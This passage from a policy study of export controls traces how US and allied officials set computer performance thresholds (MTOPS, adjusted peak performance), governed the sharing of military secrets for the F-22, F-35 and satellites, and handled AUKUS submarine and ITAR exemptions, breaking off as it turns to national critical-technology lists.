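| Sensitive List | Key element "directly related" to the capability | Advanced conventional military capabilities |
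| Very Sensitive List | Key element "essential" for the capability | The most advanced conventional military capabilities |

An item qualifies for either of the shorter lists only if the spread of the capability would also "significantly undermine" the arrangement's objectives. The Sensitive List is not supposed to include materials or components in general commercial use. It includes certain image intensifier tubes, which are used in night-vision equipment. The Very Sensitive List includes materials designed to absorb radar waves, which helps to hide aircraft.

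Members have promised "extreme vigilance" over Very Sensitive items. The recommended practices include licensing each export separately, checking whether the quantity and quality suit the buyer's stated purpose, and sometimes visiting the buyer before deciding. These are not binding, and not every member follows all of them. The United States lets exporters ship some Sensitive items under licence exceptions, but they must report those going to non-members. According to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, the United States has removed Very Sensitive items from most exceptions, though some exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada still qualify.

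Computers were hard to classify under these criteria. Officials agreed that computers mattered to weapons designers, but struggled for three decades to specify which ones were dangerous and which ones they could still control.

### Measuring a supercomputer

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer sold to a communist country. This became impractical once factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. It still wanted to restrict supercomputers, which were useful for designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and tracking submarines, so it needed a way to distinguish them from personal computers.

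*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how officials set the threshold. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of the ten or so most powerful machines, identified by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers complained that licensing decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of 160 million floating-point operations per second (arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions). That was the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a supercomputer then 12 years old.

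In 1991 the two governments agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure that CoCom had adopted the year before. To rate a processor, an engineer worked out how many operations it could complete per second in theory, then multiplied the result by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each operation. The adjustment was one-third plus the word length divided by 96, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. A processor that could perform 300 million 32-bit operations a second was therefore rated at 200 MTOPS, just above the threshold. To rate the whole machine, the engineer combined the ratings of all its processors.

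Buyers in many countries had to accept safeguards on any computer above the threshold, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded its use, and limits on who could use it. India had faced such limits in 1986, when its weather bureau installed a Cray that other scientists were not allowed to use. Frustrated by the cost and the restrictions, Indian engineers built their own supercomputers, though these still depended on Western microprocessors. They introduced the Param 8600 in 1992, and by 1995 more than 30 Param machines were in use in India, Russia and several Western countries.

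Meanwhile, ordinary computers were reaching the threshold. When President Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's products exceeded it. His administration wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS but raised it to 1,500 in early 1994, after talks with Japan.

### A test for thresholds

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a repeatable method. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if some important military work requires very powerful computers, some country of concern is capable of doing that work, and the computers have features that make them possible to control. If either of the first two conditions fails, there is no reason for a control, and if the third fails, the control won't work.

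These conditions set a range for the threshold. The lower bound is the power of the best computer that governments can no longer control or the best one already in use in a country of concern, whichever is greater. The upper bound depends on the smallest computer that can usefully do the military work. A threshold below this range burdens companies without keeping computers from anyone, while one above it releases computers powerful enough for military work. If the lower bound rises above the needs of every important application, a threshold is no longer worthwhile.

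To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues considered six features besides raw power: a computer's size, its age, how easily a buyer can upgrade it, how many the maker has sold, whether dealers sell it, and the price of the cheapest version. Most of these made the Silicon Graphics Challenge hard to control. The company had sold several thousand, many through dealers, and a customer could buy a small version below the threshold and add processor boards later without the company's help. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such computers became uncontrollable about two years after launch, when a second-hand market had developed. They also examined Russian, Chinese and Indian machines, but found that American workstations had overtaken them.

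For the upper bound, they asked the people who did the military work how powerful a computer they needed at minimum. The answer often depended on how soon they needed the result. A decoded message might be useless if breaking the code took more than a day, and a system for detecting missiles might have only seconds. Some famous projects needed surprisingly little computing power. Engineers could design the F-22 fighter on less than a supercomputer, so restricting supercomputers could not stop another country from doing similar design work. Better software also lowers the minimum for a given task over time.

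*Building on the Basics* put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. It found a group of weapons research applications that started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, that started at about 10,000. There was therefore room to set a threshold below both groups in 1995, but the study's forecast implied that the lower bound would pass the start of the first group within about two years. The study recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year.

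The method's great advantage was its ability to show that a control had stopped being useful. Its weak point was the evidence available for each bound. The team had about three months, and the military data it collected covered only American uses. Such data do not necessarily show what a Chinese or Pakistani laboratory could do with the same computer.

### Four tiers of countries

The Clinton administration relied heavily on the study when it changed the rules in January 1996. The administration sorted countries into four tiers using six criteria: weapons programmes of concern, membership of non-proliferation and export control regimes, the quality of their export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions, and licensing history. The table, based on two GAO reports, shows the computing power above which an export needed a licence.

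| Tier | Countries | January 1996 | August 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2 | Parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | 10,000 MTOPS | 45,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users; 2,000 for military users and others of concern | 28,000 MTOPS for all users |
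| 4 | Countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya | Exports essentially banned | Exports essentially banned |

The tier 3 limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users fitted the study's findings, because the first group of military applications began at that level. The limit of 2,000 for military users was well below the study's estimate of what could be controlled, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. A lower limit for a known weapons laboratory can still make sense, because the seller may recognise the buyer's name even when nobody can track the model of computer.

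The new rules greatly reduced licensing. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a tier 3 customer was civilian or military, which was especially hard in China. Between January 1996 and September 1997 American companies sent 77 of these computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

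Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object. They also had to check every such computer after delivery, but a visit could confirm only that the machine was where it should be. Energy Department experts told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was being used for. China did not allow these visits until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998.

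### The argument over the evidence

In September 1998 GAO concluded that the government had relaxed the controls on weak evidence. The Stanford study had not shown that the computers were uncontrollable. Its estimates of the number of sales at which a model became hard to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand, and it had not calculated what better tracking would cost. The government had also not assessed what countries of concern would do with the computers before it raised the limits.

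GAO also concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. It found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Russia, China and India were building only small numbers of lower-quality machines.

The Commerce Department replied that this kind of foreign availability was an outdated Cold War test, because computers now moved freely around the world. GAO pointed out that the department had recently written in its own annual report that setting controls above the level of foreign availability was the key to making them effective.

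Both sides had a point. GAO showed that a Chinese institute would struggle to buy a computer equivalent to an American one from a foreign manufacturer, but the Commerce Department was more worried that the institute could get the American machine itself through a dealer or the second-hand market. There was little good evidence on how often that happened. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence of any country of concern illegally upgrading an exported computer.

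An Energy Department study completed in June 1998, two and a half years after the rules changed, gave a better answer on military use. It found that powerful computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could now make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because their tests that May had given them data. A new nuclear state would probably build a simple weapon, for which personal computers were good enough. China and a new nuclear state therefore had such different needs that no single threshold could deal with both.

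The Stanford researchers updated their work the same year in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998). They judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military applications, but it was increasingly hard to find one that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern and impossible without a computer that governments could still control.

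### Clusters of ordinary machines

The threshold applied to single computers, but engineers were learning to connect many cheap ones and divide a problem among them. Goodman and colleagues had already recognised in 1995 that these clusters were uncontrollable, because their parts were ordinary workstations, standard network equipment and free software. They nevertheless gave clusters little weight in setting the lower bound, because the connections were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Clusters worked well for problems such as image analysis, where each machine could handle its share alone, but badly for weather prediction, where the processors constantly need each other's results.

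By May 1999 a technical committee that advised the Commerce Department was reporting clusters made from readily available parts and rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. So when the government raised the tier 3 threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, a buyer could already assemble a machine with two and a half times that rating without a licence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". An Indian computer facility on the US Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. In December 2000 GAO declared the control system ineffective.

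Supporters of the controls could answer that a rating of 70,000 MTOPS exaggerated what a cluster could do. Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. The 1995 study had also argued that making a rival spend more time, money and effort was useful even if the rival eventually succeeded. These are fair arguments for controlling tightly connected supercomputers, but they don't justify a 28,000 MTOPS limit on every type of machine.

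The administration defended the higher threshold on different grounds. It told Congress that most countries lacked the experience to put such computers to military use, and that American companies needed export sales to keep their technical lead. It based the number on industry forecasts that a new chip would soon be rated at 6,100 MTOPS, giving a four-chip computer a rating of about 24,000, and that eight-chip machines rated at 26,000 would be widely available early in 2001. It set the threshold slightly above those ratings.

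This took account of the lower bound and largely ignored the upper one. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but GAO found only 22 of them in the president's report. The administration raised the limit again in January 2001, to 85,000 MTOPS, and GAO again found the justification inadequate. In 2002 President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 MTOPS, partly because the industry expected servers with 32 Itanium processors to become common. GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a machine, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. Each new threshold depended on forecasts, which by then could be too high or too low.

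Experts suggested several other ways to control computer exports. One was to count processors, but they could not agree on what a processor was. Another was to control only machines fast enough for the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so that the threshold would rise automatically. Sandia National Laboratory proposed lifting controls on a model once companies had sold perhaps 100 or 500 at home, though a government official objected that sales figures have nothing to do with security. Remote monitoring of exported computers would have needed the buyer's cooperation, and the buyer could tamper with the equipment. None of these ideas would have stopped anyone from building a cluster.

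### A new formula

By 2005 experts agreed that MTOPS ranked computers badly. It overstated the performance of machines made from ordinary chips, and calculating it sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design details. The United States and Japan proposed a replacement called adjusted peak performance, and the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains the calculation, which American exporters began using in April 2006.

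The new formula counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. The exporter multiplies each processor's clock speed by the number of results it produces per cycle, then by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, or 0.3 for others. The exporter then adds the figures for all the processors to get a total in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second.

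For example, an ordinary AMD processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and performed two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion operations a second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT, so a server with four of these processors comes to 0.00624 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 processors of the same speed comes to about 1.6 WT, more than twice the 0.75 WT limit in force in 2006.

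Suppose a buyer connects 256 of the four-processor servers with Ethernet, the standard office network. Like the Cray, the cluster has 1,024 processors, but its rating is still 0.00624 WT because exporters do not add together the ratings of machines connected by common commercial networks. The Cray's processors all count because they share a specially designed network. The two ratings differ by a factor of 256, although for many problems the systems differ far less in usefulness.

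The new rule had a sound basis, since officials could still control the fast connections in a Cray but had lost control of ordinary servers years before. The bureau argued that the rule restored credibility by concentrating on specialised, top-end machines that only a few companies could make. But the figures now left out clusters, so they no longer showed the closing gap. The bureau treated InfiniBand, a fast commercial network, like Ethernet. Summit, the American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2018, used InfiniBand, so the 2006 guidance would have given it the rating of a single node.

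The new threshold became outdated as quickly as the old one. Wassenaar members raised it in several steps, and in 2021 they agreed on 70 WT, more than 90 times the original limit. AMD (2026) rates its most powerful listed server chip at 5.391 WT, so one chip now has seven times the power that counted as a controlled supercomputer in 2006. The formula also gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic. AI chips do most of their work on much shorter numbers, so American officials had to find another measure when they decided to restrict these chips in 2022.

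## Sharing weapons technology with allies, from fighter aircraft to AUKUS submarines

When American officials licensed computer exports, they often had little idea who would end up using the machines. They usually know who is buying a fighter aircraft, because such sales need government approval and the buyer is another government, often an ally. They still have to decide how much information about the aircraft to share. An air force can't fly an aircraft without its manuals. It will also want to know which enemy radars can detect the aircraft, and it may ask for the software code to make its own changes.

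### How officials decide what an ally may see

The National Disclosure Policy governs the release of classified American military information to foreign governments. The policy is secret, but the Department of Defense's *United States National Disclosure Policy* (2001), a fact sheet that an official presented at a conference in Canberra, describes its main parts. No foreign government is entitled to American military secrets, and the United States shares them only when it sees a clearly defined advantage to itself.

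The policy divides the information into eight categories. For each country that regularly receives American secrets, a committee sets the highest level of classified information that officials may release in each category. The fact sheet gives an example chart of unnamed countries, two of which appear here.

| Category | What it covers | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Organisation and training | Tactics and doctrine | Secret | Confidential |
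| 2. Equipment and munitions | Operating and maintaining weapons already in production or service | Secret | Confidential |
| 3. Applied research and development | Designs and engineering data for weapons still in development | Confidential | None |
| 4. Production | Specifications and manufacturing techniques | Confidential | None |
| 5. Combined operations | Plans for joint operations and exercises | None | None |
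| 6. US order of battle | American forces in a particular area | None | None |
| 7. North American defence | Plans and equipment for defending the continent | None | None |
| 8. Military intelligence | Information about other countries' forces | Top Secret | Secret |

Country A can read Secret manuals for an aircraft it has bought but only Confidential information on how to build one, in line with the Bucy report's advice. Both countries' limits are highest for military intelligence, perhaps because an ally can use a report on an enemy's forces without learning how American weapons work.

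The limits do not give a country a right to anything. Before each release, an official must also be satisfied on five points:

- The release is consistent with American foreign policy towards the recipient.
- It is consistent with American military security. For advanced technology, the risk must be reasonable even if the information leaks.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
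- The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
- The release contains only what its purpose requires.

The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), the directive that put the policy into practice, illustrates the last point with an arms sale. The buyer may receive information on operation, maintenance and training, but officials must withhold research data and production know-how.

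The fourth test compares the value of a secret with the benefit of sharing it, but there is no common unit for measuring the two. The directive counts a stronger ally as a benefit in itself, so an official who wants to help a close ally can probably always argue that the test is met. There is better evidence for the third test, which is whether the other government intends to protect American secrets and is able to. That government signs a security agreement to show its intention, and American experts visit to check its ability. It can inspect American security in return.

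The recipient must also agree to get written American permission before passing the information to anyone else, or even acknowledging that it has it. It can use the information only for agreed purposes, must share it only with people who have security clearance and need it, and must report any suspected leak.

Officials release information in stages. Before a sale they normally disclose nothing above Confidential, and they withhold details of a weapon's vulnerabilities until the buyer has committed to buying it. They are not allowed to propose a sale that would require secret information until someone has authorised its release, because a foreign government might take the proposal as a promise. In war, however, a senior American commander can give allies fighting alongside American forces information up to Top Secret if combined operations require it.

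A release that exceeds a country's limit or fails one of the five tests needs an exception. Most requests go to the National Disclosure Policy Committee, whose general members represent the State Department, the Pentagon, the three military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's decisions must be unanimous, but its members lack the veto that CoCom's members had. If they split, the chairman decides, and a member who disagrees has ten working days to appeal to the defence secretary or deputy secretary. Few disclosures need an exception. In 2001 officials were making about 12,000 disclosure decisions a year, nearly all under authority that the policy delegated to them.

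### Separate reviews for stealth and other sensitive technology

Some technologies need further approval. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes specialised reviews for stealth, secure communications, night vision, satellite navigation and items covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime. A request for a stealth fighter with night-vision equipment and military GPS might go through three of these reviews. One refusal is enough to block the sale, although officials often look for an alternative. If the only objection is to the aircraft's radio, for example, they may offer a different one.

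About 7,000 arms sales a year go through some form of release review, and most are routine. One official estimated that more than 70 percent are follow-ons to earlier sales, such as updates to equipment the buyer already has, and a disclosure officer can approve these on precedent. The slow cases tend to involve the newest technology or the most prominent buyers, so allies notice them disproportionately.

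Nobody is in charge of the whole release process, which officials described to GAO as "hydra-headed". The disclosure committee has ten days to consider an exception, but the National Security Agency, which leads the review of secure communications, has no fixed deadline. The Navy estimated that it needed 126 more staff for release work.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials cut some reviews from the usual year to weeks, and a few to hours, by working overtime and putting other countries' requests aside. This suggests that cases normally spend much of that year waiting for someone to look at them. But State Department officials warned that going faster could be dangerous, because reviewers have to think through the effects of each release.

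The Pentagon began reforms in November 2025 and had completed 26 of 33 planned actions by May 2026. The reforms include common measures of how long reviews take, which the military departments had lacked. Congress wanted broader changes. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025) orders the Pentagon to recommend how the disclosure policy should deal with newer technologies such as artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons, and to make the military departments' tiers of countries comparable. It also requires an annual audit of refused licences.

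### The F-22 and the F-35

The United States kept the F-22 stealth fighter to itself but developed the F-35 with eight partner countries. Since 1998, Congress has prohibited the government from spending money to approve foreign sales of the F-22, under the Obey Amendment. The ban applies to every country, including those that fly other advanced American aircraft.

Japan was the most serious would-be buyer of the F-22. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) sets out the arguments for and against a sale. A sale would have kept the production line open when the US Air Force wanted 381 aircraft but could afford only 183, and it would have strengthened an ally that faced North Korea and a growing Chinese air force. Japan had a good record of not re-exporting American technology, but its military personnel had leaked secret data on the Aegis naval weapon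 system in 2002. Japan would probably have wanted to build the aircraft itself, which would have given it production know-how. South Korea and Israel might then have asked for the same aircraft.

Lifting the export ban would not have been enough to make the F-22 available to allies. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*, General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief, said the fighter had never been designed for export and that producing a version fit to release, even to Japan, would be very expensive. Production ended with no exports, and Japan chose the F-35 in 2011. Refusing to share the F-22 protected its technology but meant giving up foreign orders that might have made a larger fleet affordable for the United States.

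The F-35 was a multinational project from the start. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) describes three levels of partnership. Britain, the only first-level partner, contributed about $2 billion to development. Italy and the Netherlands were at the second level, and Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were at the third. Partners that contributed more had more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office. Partners' companies could compete for work but had no guaranteed share.

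Britain wanted the F-35's source code, the readable form of its software that programmers need to change it. Without the code, British engineers could add a new weapon or alter how the aircraft used its sensors only if the Americans did the work or supplied the tools. The code would also have shown them how the aircraft combines sensor data, one of its main advantages. By late 2005 there were fears that Britain would leave the programme, according to Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*.

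President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair settled the dispute in 2006 by agreeing that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", the ability to operate, upgrade and maintain its aircraft independently. They did not publish the details. In November 2009 a Pentagon official said that no partner would receive the source code. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009) reported that the ban included Australia and Israel. Britain replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to receive the rest, according to Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*.

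Both governments could claim to be keeping the 2006 agreement because "operational sovereignty" did not necessarily mean having the code. The Americans planned a facility that would make software changes and distribute them to partners. Britain, Australia and Canada also set up a joint laboratory in Florida to prepare mission data, the files the aircraft uses to recognise enemy radars and missiles. This gave Britain control over the information it would need to change most often in a war, but not over the timetable for larger changes. In 2025 Britain's National Audit Office reported that Meteor and Spear 3, two missiles Britain wanted to fit to its F-35s, would not be ready until the early 2030s.

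Moore, Ito and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime*, collected the views of nine people from British companies and seven from government who had worked on or followed the F-35 fighter. Most accepted that the United States should protect sensitive technology, but they objected that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting items on the munitions list, treated simple parts much like secret ones. Requests generally took six to nine months. After a fire at one supplier, a company decided to wait for the factory to be rebuilt because getting approval for a replacement would have been harder.

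The industry group gave an average rating of 6.0 and the officials 5.3 when asked to rate from 1 to 10 whether American rules had caused major delays. Three of the nine industry respondents gave a 10, and three gave a 3 or less. The sample was small, and several people said it was hard to separate delays caused by ITAR from the usual difficulties of building a complex aircraft with foreign companies. Even so, James Arbuthnot, who chaired the House of Commons Defence Committee, publicly advised British companies to design products without American parts.

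These restrictions have not put off many buyers. Manufacturers had delivered more than 1,200 F-35s by January 2026, and 20 countries had joined the program or ordered aircraft, according to EurAsian Times (2026). Governments that want a Western stealth fighter have no other choice, which gives Washington unusual freedom to set the terms.

### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35 fighters, and its factories made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. It also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that S-400 radars operating near F-35s would collect data on how to detect the aircraft, and that Russia might obtain it. On 17 July 2019, days after the first S-400 components arrived, the White House announced that Turkey was out of the F-35 programme.

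The United States could enforce Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme because it still had Turkey's aircraft. Turkey had formally accepted its first four, but they were in Arizona, where Turkish pilots were training. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion towards the programme. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on finding new suppliers after the removal, and Turkish factories continued to make some parts for longer than planned.

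If Turkey had already been flying the F-35 at home, Washington would have had to rely on withholding spare parts and software updates. In January 2026, EurAsian Times still listed Turkey among at least eight countries whose interest in the aircraft the United States had turned down.

### Moving satellites on and off the munitions list

The United States applied the same weapons rules to commercial communications satellites between 1999 and 2014. Telephone and television companies bought these satellites, often from American manufacturers, and chose the rockets to launch them. In 1996, President Clinton had moved the last of these satellites still under State Department control to the Commerce Department, which is generally more lenient with exporters.

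Some American satellites went up on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996 one rocket crashed just after lift-off with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, took part in a review of the Chinese investigation. American investigators later concluded that the review had given China advice that could also make its missiles more reliable. In 1998 Congress ordered commercial satellites back onto the munitions list, and the change took effect in March 1999. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million.

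The engineers' offence was sharing know-how, but the new law restricted satellites, their parts and technical discussions with customers everywhere, including in NATO countries. A European satellite containing a listed American part needed American permission to go to a third country. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

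American satellite makers lost market share after 1999, but estimates of the loss vary. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83 percent before the change to 50 percent by 2008. By another, it fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The share depends on whether it is measured in satellites, orders, revenue or exports. Customers also ordered only about 20 large satellites a year, so a few contracts could shift it.

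The industry blamed the rule for most of the decline, but the late 1990s had been unusually good for American manufacturers, which were building dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. Both networks soon went bankrupt, and demand for new satellites fell after the telecommunications boom ended in 2000. European manufacturers were also merging and improving their products. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to export controls. That was serious for firms that depended on foreign customers, but much too small to explain the whole decline in the more dramatic figures.

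In 2012 the State and Defense departments told Congress that the government could move most communications satellites off the munitions list without harming national security. Congress restored the president's power to do so in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department control in November 2014. Exports to China remained prohibited. America's market share since then is a poor measure of the change's effect, because SpaceX has transformed the industry by building thousands of satellites for its own network.

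### Naval reactors for Australia

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop other advanced weapons together. Australia cancelled a contract for French diesel-electric submarines. Nuclear submarines can stay underwater for months and travel long distances much faster than diesel-electric ones, which matters to Australia because it expects to operate far from home.

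American officials guard naval reactors more closely than almost any other military technology. The 1992 disclosure directive prohibits sharing even unclassified information about them, except under an agreement made through the Atomic Energy Act. The United States made such an agreement with Britain in 1958, as part of the Mutual Defence Agreement, and shared the technology with no other country for more than 60 years.

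An agreement that took effect in February 2022 let the three governments exchange information, so that Australia could train people and plan the programme. A second agreement, which replaced it in January 2025, also allows the United States and Britain to transfer reactors, fuel and equipment to Australia. Australia must compensate them for nuclear liabilities connected with the transfers. Either supplier can withdraw with a year's notice.

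Under the plan announced in March 2023, Australia will buy three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option on two more. Britain and Australia will then build a new British-designed class with American technology, and the first Australian-built submarine is due in the early 2040s. Australia estimated the total cost at A$268 billion to A$368 billion over about 30 years.

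American shipyards may be a bigger obstacle to AUKUS than secrecy. They have been completing about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year, roughly half the rate needed to supply the American and Australian navies. Australia is contributing $3 billion to expand them. American law requires the president to certify before any transfer that it will not weaken the US Navy's underwater forces, so a future president could refuse to hand over a submarine after Australia had spent years preparing for it. The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS in 2025 and continued it.

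### Submarine fuel and nuclear inspection

American and British naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop a country without nuclear weapons, such as Australia, from having nuclear-powered submarines. Article 14 of Australia's inspection agreement with the IAEA lets Australia remove nuclear material from normal inspection while it is in non-explosive military use. No country had ever used such a provision.

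Australia argues that the risk of diversion is very low. It will receive the fuel inside complete, welded reactors that need no refuelling during a submarine's life. Australia does not have the chemical processing plants needed to turn that fuel into a weapon, and it has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the programme. It also accepts the wider inspections of an Additional Protocol. Australia has been negotiating an arrangement with the IAEA so that the agency can still account for the material.

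China has objected to nuclear powers transferring weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. Many Western specialists trust Australia but worry about the next country to use Article 14. Brazil is developing its own nuclear submarine, and Iran has spoken of wanting one. A government that enriches its own uranium could withdraw some from inspection for a submarine and make a bomb while inspectors couldn't see it, and welded reactors like Australia's would not prevent this.

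This objection is a stronger criticism of Article 14 than of the Australian programme, because the provision would exist without AUKUS. But the first case will influence what inspectors can demand later. If Australia accepts intrusive checks, the IAEA can ask others to do the same, although a country that makes its own fuel would still be harder to monitor. More cases may follow soon. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and agreed to work with it on obtaining fuel.

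### Trade without licences among the AUKUS countries

Besides submarines, the three AUKUS governments want to develop weapons together in fields such as undersea drones, hypersonic missiles and artificial intelligence. ITAR applied to many of the conversations their engineers needed to have. In December 2023, Congress offered Australia and Britain an exemption on condition that their export controls were comparable to those of the United States.

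The condition led Australia to tighten its own law, which from 2024 required permits to supply controlled technology to some foreign nationals inside the country, much like the American deemed export rule. In April 2024 the State Department was still not ready to certify the two allies, according to *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (Harris, 2024). The department certified them that August, and the exemption began in September.

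The State Department (2024) rule also sped up licensing for some exports to Australia, Britain and Canada that still need approval. Britain issued a matching licence for its own exporters, the *Open general licence (AUKUS nations)*, which covers military and dual-use goods moving among Australia, Britain and the United States.

An authorised company can now send most American defence goods and technical data to another authorised company in the three AUKUS countries without a licence, provided the transfer is below a value limit and includes nothing on the Excluded Technology List. Authorised companies do not need separate American consent for retransfers among themselves, according to the UK government's *AUKUS* (2026) guidance, but they still need it to send anything outside the group. More than 700 Australian and British organisations have qualified, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department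 of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*.

That list covers the technologies the State Department considers too sensitive to transfer without a licence, including many missile and stealth items. Naval reactors remain under a separate agreement. Industry groups want a shorter list. In Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025), an analyst complained that the rules can determine whether an Australian technician may even look at a piece of technology. Robertson's *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (2024) reported that two senior House Republicans had warned that the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China.

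The industry's complaint has merit because AUKUS is meant to develop some of the same technologies that the list excludes. But a shorter exclusion list would give hundreds of organisations access to those technologies without an official reviewing each transfer. The State Department kept the list in its final rule, published in the Federal Register in December 2025. According to DLA Piper (2026), the rule also added a second exemption and clarified that national government departments in Britain and Australia count as authorised users. Companies must still check before each transfer that the recipient remains on the list of authorised users.

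Before the exemption started, the Australian government predicted that it would free more than 70 percent of ITAR-controlled exports from the United States to Australia from licensing. It also expected companies to need about 900 fewer Australian permits a year, for trade worth A$5 billion. Both figures are forecasts of eligible trade, and there is little official evidence of how much faster goods have moved since the exemption began.

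The exemption will probably have a modest effect on Australia's total arms trade. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of American defence trade with Australia went through government-to-government sales, which already avoid ordinary export licences. In January 2026 the department said it was not changing that process for Australia or Britain, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The exemption mainly helps companies that deal directly with each other. Their deals may be a small share of total trade but still matter to joint development, since a delayed drawing can hold up a whole project.

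Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 had already exempted some trade with approved British and Australian users, but companies made little use of them, which is another reason for caution. The new exemption is broader and has attracted more organisations. In December 2025, 15 months after it began, American and Australian ministers were still encouraging companies and officials to make the most practical use of it. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026) repeated that call in August and described the three countries as having "moved toward" licence-free trade.

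## National lists of critical technologies, 2018 to 2026

In the 2010s, American officials began to worry about technologies that had hardly become products, such as quantum computers, and about Chinese investors buying into the small companies developing them. Officials deciding whether to share a fighter aircraft or a submarine reactor know what it can do, but for early-stage technologies nobody can yet write the technical limit that separates a dangerous product from a harmless one. A control list is of little use without such limits, so governments started listing whole fields instead.

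*Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, gives another reason. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China uses civilian research and business partnerships to strengthen its armed forces, so a Chinese buyer's civilian purpose reassured American officials less than it once had. European governments also worried about depending on other countries for technologies that many industries need. *De-risking in action*, a paper from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, described this attention to "enabling" technologies, and not just dual-use ones, as new thinking.

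A list of broad fields doesn't work for export licensing, because an exporter can't tell from the words "artificial intelligence" whether a particular program needs permission. But such a list can help research agencies decide what to fund and officials decide which foreign takeovers to examine.

### The tests in the 2018 Act

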